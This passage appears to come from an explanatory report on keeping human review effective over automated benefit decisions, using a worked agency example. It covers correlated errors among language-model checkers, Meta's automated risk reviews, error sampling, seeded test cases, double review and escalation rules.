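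Reviewers also need to know that disagreeing won't damage their careers. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that an expert who overrules a program and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing can seem safer. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said that they represented their employer's point of view, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test whether protecting reviewers from career damage would have changed that. If an agency questions staff only about their overrides, they will learn to approve. It can at least investigate wrong approvals as seriously as wrong overrides, and judge both by what the reviewer could have known at the time.

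Finally, the agency can have people decide some cases with the software's output switched off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend this for doctors, along with separate records of their performance with and without AI. They accept that people will practise some skills less once a tool takes over a task, and see danger only when an institution fails to preserve the skills it will need if the tool is missing or wrong.

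If each reviewer at the example agency spent one hour a week deciding cases unaided, this would take 60 of the agency's 1,500 hours. At 15 minutes a case, the team would decide 240 cases in that time instead of the usual 300, or about 60 fewer a week. The cases should be an ordinary mixture, including some with untidy employer records, because new reviewers who have worked out a few strange payslips themselves are more likely to question the next one.

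## Letting software do part of the checking

The example agency has 60 reviewers doing work that 160 used to do, so it may turn to more software. A program could prepare each file, so that the caseworker who opens the rent claim finds the payslips already laid out. A program could also assess the refusal separately and alert her when its result differs. Or a program could replace her for a whole class of cases, such as simple claims.

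When software prepares a file or gives a second opinion, a reviewer still makes the decision and may notice the software's mistakes. If software replaces the reviewer, nobody is there to notice them. Agreement between two programs also doesn't count as human involvement under the ICO's criteria, so the agency would owe the affected claimants the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

### Preparing the file

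If preparation cut the agency's reviews from 12 minutes to 9, about the same saving as with the tool for checking default judgments, its 60 reviewers could handle 10,000 cases a week instead of 7,500. With cases picked at random, they would see 400 wrong decisions and correct 280, up from 210. But that gain would disappear if working from prepared files lowered the share of wrong decisions they caught from 70% to 52.5%.

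A program could leave out the part of the file that matters. Its summary of the rent claim might report that the claimant's latest monthly income is above the limit. That matches the tax records but omits the empty month that followed, which is the only clue that something is wrong, and automation bias makes a reviewer less likely to look for it. It is safer to have the program collect the documents, put the wages in order and link each figure to its source, and leave the conclusion to the caseworker.

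### What a second opinion adds

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of the wrong decisions she sees, and a checking program also misses 30% of them. If their misses are unrelated, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the wrong decisions get past both. In practice some errors are hard for both to catch, so the share is higher. If each checker misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that gets past both is m² + r × m(1 − m). With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%.

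With good routing, the agency's reviewers see 640 wrong decisions a week and miss 192 of them.

| Correlation between misses | Share both miss | Reviewers' misses that the program catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 134 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 67 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 |

The program will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly disputes 5% of the 6,860 correct decisions in the same pile, reviewers will have 343 files to recheck in addition to the 67 real errors it catches in the middle row. Rechecking all 410 would take 82 hours, or just over an hour per error found, compared with more than three hours per correction in ordinary review. A second opinion can therefore be worth having even when half its potential is lost.

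Checkers often miss the same errors because they rely on the same information. Even an advanced program will confirm the rent refusal if it tests it against the tax records, because the mistake is in those records. Bank statements would be a better test, as would a simple rule that flags anyone whose wages double one month and disappear the next. The rule is crude, but its errors are mostly unrelated to those of the software that made the decision.

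### How often models make the same mistake

Many newer checking tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An agency might buy its checker from a different supplier than the system being checked, expecting the two to make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

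These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they differ from the correlation in the table above. They matter most where an answer can be wrong in several ways, such as the amount of a payment. If two programs produce different wrong amounts, the mismatch shows that there is an error. When the only options are to approve or refuse, two wrong programs always agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

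More recent evidence supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote cannot identify a correct answer that only one model gives, but an organisation could refer every question on which the models disagreed to a person. At most 1.6% of answers would then be wrong and go unreviewed. But one weak model's differing answer would be enough to trigger a referral, so reviewers might receive a great many.

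Agreement among models is occasionally a sign that the official answer is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models failed, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test. If an agency's checkers all contradict a record, the agency should therefore review the record for errors.

An organization should be more wary of using a language model to estimate how often its software errs. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. They recommend calibrating such estimates against known correct answers.

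People and AI reviewers seem to overlap much less than AI reviewers do with each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer and 3.4% for two people. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Adding an AI reviewer to a human one therefore brings almost as much variety as adding a second person, but three AI reviewers together matched only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that people made.

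To affect a decision, a second opinion from software also has to change a reviewer's mind. The AI conference AAAI-26 tried AI reviews alongside human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of the people surveyed found them useful. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and 49.4% thought it had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

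### Meta's internal risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses software for more than second opinions. Before it launches a new feature, it checks whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. It created its risk review division after a $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, according to The Hans India's *Meta Replaces Privacy and Risk Teams with AI, Sparking Oversight Concerns*.

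Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of product updates. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, the team building the product fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team must do about them. The same team then confirms that it has done so. People still review some projects, including those with new risks, but the product team decides which ones. Meta was considering automating even the assessments that cover AI safety and risks to young people. Its Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the EU.

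Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applies rules that people wrote in advance, for example on deleting data, and sends a person anything those rules do not cover.

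Sherman's defence resembles the ICO's example of the shop that decides in advance which payment cards it takes. It works well for a rule on deleting data but less well for spotting a new kind of risk, because nobody can write that rule beforehand and the information comes from a team that wants to launch. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges their teams partly on launch speed. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A team that overlooks a risk will leave it off the questionnaire, so software that relies on the questionnaire won't detect it.

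Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), writing for the privacy group EPIC in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue that a model trained on Meta's past reviews would repeat the company's old threshold for approval. They add that AI cannot identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns. The warning about the threshold is sound wherever a company trains software on its own approvals, and written rules can preserve an old standard just as well. The claim about new risks seems too strong, because the AI reviewers of scientific papers raised many valid points that people had not. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want regulators to require risk assessments that outsiders can examine, which would help settle the question.

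The job cuts followed in October 2025. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told risk staff that after the move away from manual reviews "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did", according to Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push*. Meta did not disclose the number, but The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), drawing on the New York Times, put it above 100 and said that most of those cut reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. The Hans India reported that employees described a "gutting" of the department, while a spokesperson said the change reflected the programme's maturity. The cut was small compared with the more than 3,000 people who focus primarily on privacy, according to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, but it fell mostly on reviewers.

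In March 2026, Meta gave its fullest account so far in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). The company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. In most cases, AI now does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. Meta aims to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default". The software also scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Its errors could then depend less on what a team puts in the questionnaire.

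Protti says the results are clear, but gives no error rates. He also does not say how often the experts change the first pass, or whether they check every review or only some. His description could fit either a careful second look at each project or an occasional audit of a system that approves nearly everything.

### Meta's content moderators

Meta is making a similar change in content moderation, where it makes decisions directly about users. Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*, citing the Italian news agency ANSA, reports that the company will gradually stop using outside contractors to moderate posts and rely more on its own language models. People will design, train and evaluate the systems, and will continue to make critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. In June 2026, MediaPost's *Meta To Use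 LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* reported that Meta was speeding up the change and would send more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year.

The company says its AI can handle 98% of the languages used online, up from about 80 languages previously. That is an advantage if nobody was checking posts in the others, but the figure does not measure how often the system mistakes a joke for a threat in any of them. Meta had also claimed in 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, and used them to screen out posts that it was "highly confident" were harmless, so that reviewers could concentrate on likelier violations. As with any confidence threshold, if the software clears a harmful post with high confidence, reviewers will not see it, and appeals against disabled accounts would not bring it to light either.

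### Twice as much code to review

Meta's accounts don't show whether the quality of the remaining human reviews changed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this question using records from another company, an unnamed mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the product.

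The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, active developers were proposing an average of 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total changes grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled even though no one had cut the team.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
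|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Merged into the product | 91% | 85% |

Throughout the period, about half of all changes got a human approval with no comment. The company kept pace with the growth in volume by letting more changes skip human review, and the remaining human reviews did not get faster. The slowest tenth of changes that received a human review with comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the growth, and at least 73 hours in 2026.

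He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The share of changes that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, though He and colleagues could not tell whether a fix concerned the same code.

The merge rate shows that the company used most of the extra work instead of leaving it in a queue. It can't show that the review was good, because a reviewer who approved everything would also produce a high merge rate.

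Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the review. If lax checking had let through many serious faults, developers would probably have undone a larger share of their work, so He and colleagues reasonably take the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the rate leaves out faults that nobody has found and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. A steady percentage of a growing total also means more reverts. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before.

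By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and software reviewed 84%. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that if the writing and reviewing tools rely on similar models, they will miss some of the same faults. Those faults may not be found for months.

The benefit agency's closest equivalent to a revert is reversing a refusal after a complaint. The software company has engineers to trace faults, but the agency would depend on claimants to report them. A steady rate of reversals would therefore be much weaker evidence that the agency's checking still worked.

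## Checking samples and testing the reviewers

The benefit agency can't rely on complaints to learn how often its decisions are wrong, so it has to look for errors itself. Even with good routing, 12,500 decisions a week take effect without anyone opening the file. The agency can estimate how many of those are wrong by having staff re-decide a random sample. Reviewers also approve some wrong decisions among the 7,500 they open, and the agency has to test the reviewers to find out how many.

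### How large a sample has to be

Good routing leaves 160 of the week's 800 errors in the unopened files, a rate of 1.28%. The agency doesn't know this figure and has to estimate it. The standard formula for the number of cases it needs is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of 1.28% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,940 cases. At 12 minutes each, that is 388 hours, enough to occupy about four of the 60 reviewers for four weeks. Those four would otherwise review 485 cases a week. If the agency drops the cases its ranking puts last, it loses fewer than 29 corrections a week.

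Because the agency has to guess p in advance, it should guess high. Assuming 2% raises the sample to about 3,000 cases. Halving the margin of error quadruples the sample.

With a sample of 1,940 cases, the agency would learn that roughly 100 to 220 unopened decisions a week are wrong. That is precise enough to show whether the routing works as planned. Staff could also correct the wrong decisions in the sample, about 25 of them. Another 615 people would get a wrong decision in the same four weeks without anyone noticing, and the sample helps them only if the agency acts on what it learns.

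Smaller checks can be falsely reassuring. If staff find no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence (the rule of three). This is because, with an error rate of p, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 is therefore still consistent with an error rate of 1%, or 125 wrong decisions a week. If the agency checked only 100 unopened files a month, more than a quarter of its monthly checks would find no errors.

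Staff should decide the sampled cases blind, without seeing the software's answer. Measuring review times also requires blind decisions, so one exercise can serve both purposes. When errors are this rare, the checkers' own mistakes can distort the result. If they wrongly fault 1% of the correct decisions, they will add 19 false errors to the 25 real ones. A second experienced caseworker should look at every case where the blind decision differs from the software's, which will take little time because there are only a few dozen. Errors that the checkers miss are harder to deal with. If they catch only 70%, the measured rate will be 0.9%, and the agency will overestimate the software's accuracy.

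### Auditing unemployment benefits in the United States

The US has audited unemployment benefit payments in this way since 1988. Under the Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) programme, each state draws a random sample of payments every week, for a yearly total of 360 in each of the ten smallest states and 480 in each of the others. BAM audits the outcome of each claim, regardless of how the state reached it. Investigators reconstruct the claim from facts they have verified, then record what caused any error and who was responsible, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*.

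In the year to June 2025, states overpaid 12.65% of the unemployment benefits they paid out, about $4.6 billion, and underpaid 0.50%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. The underpayment rate covers only people who received a payment, so it leaves out workers whom a state wrongly refused. BAM began auditing refusals only in 2001. In 2023, 11.26% of refusals for insufficient past earnings were wrong, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a report for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group.

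States sample 150 refusals a year for each of three reasons: too little past earnings, the way the job ended, and other grounds such as not looking for work. This is called stratified sampling. It guarantees enough cases from each group, and analysts then weight the groups by size to get an overall rate. The benefit agency would need it for small groups. If disability claims make up 2% of its unopened files, a random sample of 1,940 will include only about 39 of them. Even if all 39 are correct, the error rate for disability claims could be nearly 8%. Checking a sample of 300 disability claims would take about 52 more hours. The agency could also draw a separate sample of unopened decisions that might lead to someone losing their home, because even a low error rate matters there.

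BAM's state samples are still small. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) includes an example report for an imaginary state, with an error rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 points, from 128 refusals. The true rate could be below 6% or above 17%. A state with samples this size would struggle to tell whether its refusals had got better or worse since last year.

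The samples are more useful for finding patterns. Nationally, about 7% of refusals for low earnings came after a state had recalculated the worker's earnings without trying a different period. O'Rourke reports that 56% of these were wrong, so this small group contained over a third of all wrongful refusals for low earnings. Recalculations may be more common in difficult cases, such as when an employer has underreported wages. Some of the wrongly refused workers may already have received their money, because the 56% includes refusals that states corrected before the audit. Georgia's sample included only 11 such cases, so a single state can notice this pattern but can't measure it well.

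The recorded causes can also help identify a remedy. In Georgia, incorrect wage figures accounted for 98% of the errors in refusals for low earnings, the same kind of fault as in the rent claim. California's figures show why it is important to define an error before counting errors. About 97% of its refusals for low earnings contained some error, but only 26% were wrongful, because most of the errors were procedural and didn't change the outcome.

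BAM's main weakness is that investigators often don't speak to the people affected. In the 2024 audit they completed investigations of 98% of the sampled refusals for low earnings, but they didn't interview the claimant in 56% of the sample. Wage records may settle many of these cases, but in the rent claim the wage record was the problem. The audit can also burden the people it selects. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* warns claimants that failing to respond fully can interrupt their benefits. An agency that wants honest answers should avoid this threat and treat silence as missing data.

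From fiscal 2028, states whose audits show a payment error rate above 6% in SNAP, the US food-stamp programme, will have to pay at least 5% of benefit costs, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive. The US agriculture department put the national rate at 10.62% for fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026). The rule gives states a strong reason to reduce errors, but also a reason to find fewer of them. The people who decide sampled cases again should therefore not report to the manager whose results they are checking.

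### Going back over past decisions

Suppose three of the 25 errors in the agency's sample arose because employers had entered two months' pay together. Staff can correct those three claims immediately, but the same fault has probably affected many other people. A rate of three in 1,940 would mean about 1,000 wrong decisions from this fault among the 650,000 that go unopened in a year. Because that estimate is based on only three errors, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 2,900.

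Without waiting for a better estimate, the agency can run a look-back review, in which it searches its records for every refusal where wages doubled one month and disappeared the next, and has caseworkers decide those claims again. If the search found 3,000 claims, deciding them would take 600 hours, or 40% of the team's time for one week. The search should include refusals that the claimant never complained about and refusals that a reviewer approved, since reviewers miss this error too.

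The agency also has to decide how far back to search. If the error began when a payroll company changed its software, the search can start from the date of the change. Otherwise staff can sample earlier months until the error disappears, although a clean sample doesn't prove that the error was absent. They can do this only if the agency has kept the data that the software used at the time. Some errors leave no pattern to search for, so the agency has to either decide a whole class of claims again or take a larger sample of that class to find out what is going wrong.

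A look-back can concern a reviewer instead of the software. According to the ICO's *Human review*, guidance on checking AI decisions, organisations should have a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable. At the example agency, one reviewer decides about 6,500 cases a year, and rechecking them all would take about 1,300 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 first would take 60 hours. The ICO also expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate. They should ideally do this before the results arrive, because a manager who has seen a bad result may be tempted to call it acceptable.

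### What an override rate can hide

Many organisations already count how often reviewers change the software's decisions. This override rate is easy to collect, but it combines three things. If w is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, then

override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f

An override rate of 1% among 7,500 reviewed cases means that reviewers changed 75 decisions. Very different teams could produce that number.

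| What is happening | Wrong decisions seen | Corrected | Left wrong | Correct decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software errs in 1% of cases, reviewers catch every error | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Software errs in 10%, reviewers approve almost everything | 750 | 75 | 675 | 0 |
| Software errs in 4%, reviewers change one file in 100 at random | 300 | 3 | 297 | 72 |

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If overrides fell by half after the staff cut, the software might have improved, or the remaining reviewers might have stopped looking. Setting a target for overrides makes matters worse, because reviewers can meet it by changing correct decisions.

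The ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it, but the log doesn't show the errors that reviewers approved. To learn about those errors, the agency needs cases where it knows the right answer or can establish it independently.

### Planting known errors

Airports have a well-tested way to measure what their screeners miss. Software inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the scans of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake image. The fakes also make threats appear more often, which helps keep screeners alert.

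In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to judge one screener. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that is due to real differences in ability rather than luck. About 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, provided that screeners missed more than a tenth of the fakes on average.

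The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study had found this link in one data set but not another, so the larger study considerably strengthens the case for the method.

If 3% of the cases the agency's reviewers saw were seeded errors, the team would get 225 of them a week, which would take up 45 hours. After four weeks, the agency would know the team's overall catch rate for seeded errors to within about three percentage points. Reviewers would catch nearly all the seeded errors in the first situation in the table and about a tenth in the second, so the difference would be obvious within days.

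Judging individual reviewers takes much longer. Each would see fewer than four seeded errors a week and need about six months to reach 100. Buser and colleagues cite advice that a score with consequences for the person should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. Their data follow the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises with the number of tests, r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁), where r₁ is the original reliability, r₂ is the new reliability, and k is how many times longer the new test is. By that formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At the agency's pace, a reviewer's score would take between 11 months and two years to become reliable enough to affect their job.

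The seeded errors must also resemble real ones in kind and difficulty. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large and representative library of test items. At the agency, a seeded error as obvious as a missing signature would make all the reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. The best source of seeded errors is the wrong decisions found in the quality sample, with names and other details changed.

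Staff may also recognise a fake. At one airport about one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 such images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without that clue, screeners would miss 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7%. The effect is small enough for the test to remain useful.

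Seeded cases are harder to make realistic in casework than in X-ray screening. An X-ray image contains everything the screener can use, but a reviewer who doubts a rent refusal may telephone the employer, and an invented employer won't answer. Seeded errors therefore work best for testing whether reviewers catch mistakes that are visible in the file, and are a poor test of whether they make enquiries. The agency also has to block any letter that a seeded case would generate.

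Reviewers may resent the tests, especially after a round of job cuts. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. If the benefit agency judged reviewers this way after 100 seeded errors, a reviewer who catches 70% on average could score anywhere from 61% to 79% by chance. She would also learn to override whenever in doubt, since the score counts only the errors she catches. The agency could detect this by including some decisions it knows are correct. It would be fairer to tell reviewers they are being tested, show them each result straight away, and use the team's results to assess workloads and training before judging anyone's performance.

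### Having two people decide the same case

In blind double review, a second person decides a case without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's work, and a senior caseworker settles any disagreement. The cases are real, so reviewers have no fakes to recognise, and the second reviewer can telephone the employer. Unlike European breast screening programmes, the agency could give only a sample of its cases a second review.

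Suppose an organization draws 500 cases that reviewers have already finished, of which about 43 were wrong when they arrived. The first reviewers corrected 30 of them. A second group of reviewers also finds 30 errors, including 21 that the first group corrected. Since the first group caught 21 of the 30 errors that the second group found, its catch rate is about 70%. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

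This works only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they will find about 25 of the same errors, and the catch rate will appear to be 85% when it is 70%. As with checking software, the agency can reduce this risk by having the second reviewer consult different evidence. Seeded errors also help, because the agency knows about them even when both reviewers miss them.

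Thirty errors are also too few for a precise estimate, with a margin of about 16 points either way. Repeating the exercise every four weeks would reduce the margin to about six points after six months. Each round would take 100 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements.

Running the quality sample, the seeded errors and the double reviews continuously would take about 167 hours a week, or 11% of the 60 reviewers' time. Spreading each quality sample over three months instead of four weeks would cut this to about 7%, but the agency would take longer to notice a new fault.

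## Escalation, pauses and appeals

A caseworker who opens the rent claim may suspect the wages are wrong but be unable to prove it. The employer isn't answering the phone, and she has already used her 12 minutes. If she has nowhere to send the file, she will probably approve the refusal, or keep other claimants waiting while she investigates. Escalation lets her pass the file to someone with more expertise or authority.

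### From the reviewer to the system's owner

The file goes first to a specialist, such as a caseworker who knows payrolls and can require the employer to send records. If the specialist finds that the software's rule caused the mistake, she corrects the claim and reports the rule to the system's owner, a named manager who can change the software or switch it off. The ICO has similarly suggested that organisations register each AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) to an owner and give it a set purpose and permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

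Escalation takes review time. If the example agency's reviewers escalate 5% of cases and a specialist spends 30 minutes on each, the 60 staff can finish about 6,670 cases a week, down from 7,500. About seven of the staff would work as specialists, which is possible only if the agency has kept that many people with the right knowledge.

The specialist needs the software's answer, the data it used at the time, the documents the reviewer consulted, and a note of what the reviewer couldn't settle. A specific question, such as "Did this employer enter March and April together?", is more useful than "please check". The file should also include what the claimant stands to lose and by what date, so the specialist can take urgent cases first. The reviewer's opinion can go at the end, where it is less likely to sway the specialist.

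When a platform doesn't send the disputed post, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between online platforms and their users, decides for the user by default. This happens often, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). YouTube, which did not supply original content, told Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. The default rule is fair because only the platform can supply the missing evidence. But the platform may still not restore the post, because the EU's Digital Services Act gives these bodies no power to bind a platform (Council of the European Union, 2022). A benefit agency could commit to withdrawing any refusal for which it can't produce the data.

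Specialists should be able to approve or refuse a claim without a manager's permission. They also need a deadline, perhaps two working days if someone could lose their home and ten otherwise. Missing the deadline should have a consequence, or specialists will keep putting off the hardest files. The agency could start provisional payments on any claim that passes its deadline. Some of that money would go to people who turn out to be ineligible, and the agency would have to write it off or put them in debt.

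### Suspending payments first

When the UK tax authority, HMRC, recently investigated Child Benefit claims, claimants went without payment while they waited. In August 2025 it began a large search for people who were claiming while living abroad, using travel records that the Home Office had matched to claims. It made some early checks, then suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and wrote to ask for proof of residence. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports these details in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

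HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries by October. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of these involved ineligible claimants and 59%, or about 14,000, involved people who proved eligible or whose cases HMRC dropped after checking their employment. A few of those 14,000 may have been ineligible, because HMRC later let people confirm their residence by telephone without documents.

Staffing contributed to the problem. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked the payroll tax system for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. HMRC could not get those staff for the full rollout, so it used temporary workers. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process without formally assessing the risk.

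At the pilot's rate, keeping the check would have spared roughly 2,900 of the 23,794 claimants. Most of the eligible families would still have lost their payments, so suspending payments before families could prove their eligibility probably did more harm than dropping the check. Since March 2026, HMRC has given people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments.

### When one mistake means many

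People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and across the land border appeared in the matched data as though they had never returned. A caseworker could restore one family's Child Benefit, but only someone with authority over the matching could stop the same error from affecting other families.

HMRC had not made any one senior person responsible for the scheme, and operational staff made the key decisions. Calls from claimants increased during October, and at the end of the month HMRC stopped opening enquiries. The National Audit Office found that HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. That is fairly quick, but by then HMRC had suspended all 23,794 payments. At the end of December, about 1,000 enquiries into eligible families (7%) were still open.

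An agency can set its triggers before anything goes wrong. When cases are picked at random, each reviewer sees the double payroll entry only about once every five weeks and has little reason to suspect more than an employer's mistake. But the team as a whole corrects about eight a week. If reviewers record the cause of every correction using a short list of codes, whoever adds up the codes will see the pattern.

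The agency could require the owner to investigate whenever five corrections in a week have the same cause, or when a quality sample of 1,940 unopened files contains 40 errors instead of the expected 25. Chance alone would produce that many errors in fewer than one in 200 samples. A single error should prompt an investigation if it caused someone to lose their home.

Counting corrections won't reveal every pattern, because reviewers may be applying the same faulty rule as the software. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* describes an August 2025 report by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman on a system that automatically cancelled income support without considering job seekers' circumstances. A reviewer who only compared such a cancellation with the system's own rules could find nothing wrong. The owner should therefore also check the software when the law changes.

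Once the owner knows about the payroll fault, she can hold every refusal in which wages double one month and disappear the next. Even if this catches 90 sound refusals a week along with the 30 wrong ones, reviewing all 120 takes only 24 hours.

Pausing the whole system has become much harder since the staff cut. At 12 minutes a case, the old team of 160 could have decided all 20,000 weekly cases by hand. The 60 who remain would fall behind by 12,500 cases a week, and a manager facing that backlog will want a lot of proof before stopping anything. The agency therefore needs to be able to pause parts of the system separately. If it paused only the automated refusals, the 60 staff would have enough hours to decide those cases themselves.

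The owner also needs a rule for restarting after a pause. HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week in March 2026, with extra quality checks and follow-up calls to claimants, and raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. Restarting this cautiously is slow, since opening another 23,794 enquiries at 100 a week would take more than four and a half years. HMRC plans to increase the number further if its monitoring supports doing so.

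### Rules for too many cases

Overload can also force a pause even when the software is working normally. If 8,000 cases a week need review and the team can handle 7,500, the agency has to decide what to do with the other 500.

| What the agency does | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Lets the 500 lowest-priority decisions take effect | People with errors that nobody sees |
| Refuses those claims until someone can review them | Eligible claimants, who go without money |
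| Makes cases wait | Everyone in the queue, or the agency if it pays provisionally |
| Automates fewer decisions | The agency, and people whose cases now join the queue |
| Adds staff or overtime | The agency's budget, and the reviewers working longer |

Letting decisions through without review may do the least harm if the agency has ranked them well. If 2% of the 500 are wrong, there would be ten errors, seven of which reviewers would have corrected. The agency must treat the decisions it lets through as solely automated and offer the legal safeguards. Refusing by default could do far more harm. If 350 of the 500 people qualify for help, the agency would wrongly refuse all 350 to avoid ten errors. Default refusal makes sense only where a wrong approval would be dangerous or impossible to reverse, such as a large payment to an unverified bank account.

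Automating fewer decisions helps only when the organisation controls how much work comes in. HMRC could stop opening enquiries, but a benefit agency can't control how many people lose their jobs and claim benefits. Moving some of those claims from software to staff would lengthen the queue.

The extra 500 cases take 100 hours, so each reviewer would have to work another hour and 40 minutes a week. That is reasonable for a fortnight after a large employer closes, but reviewers who do it all year may tire and miss more errors. If the increase lasts, the agency has to recruit, and it needs one of the other rules while the recruits train.

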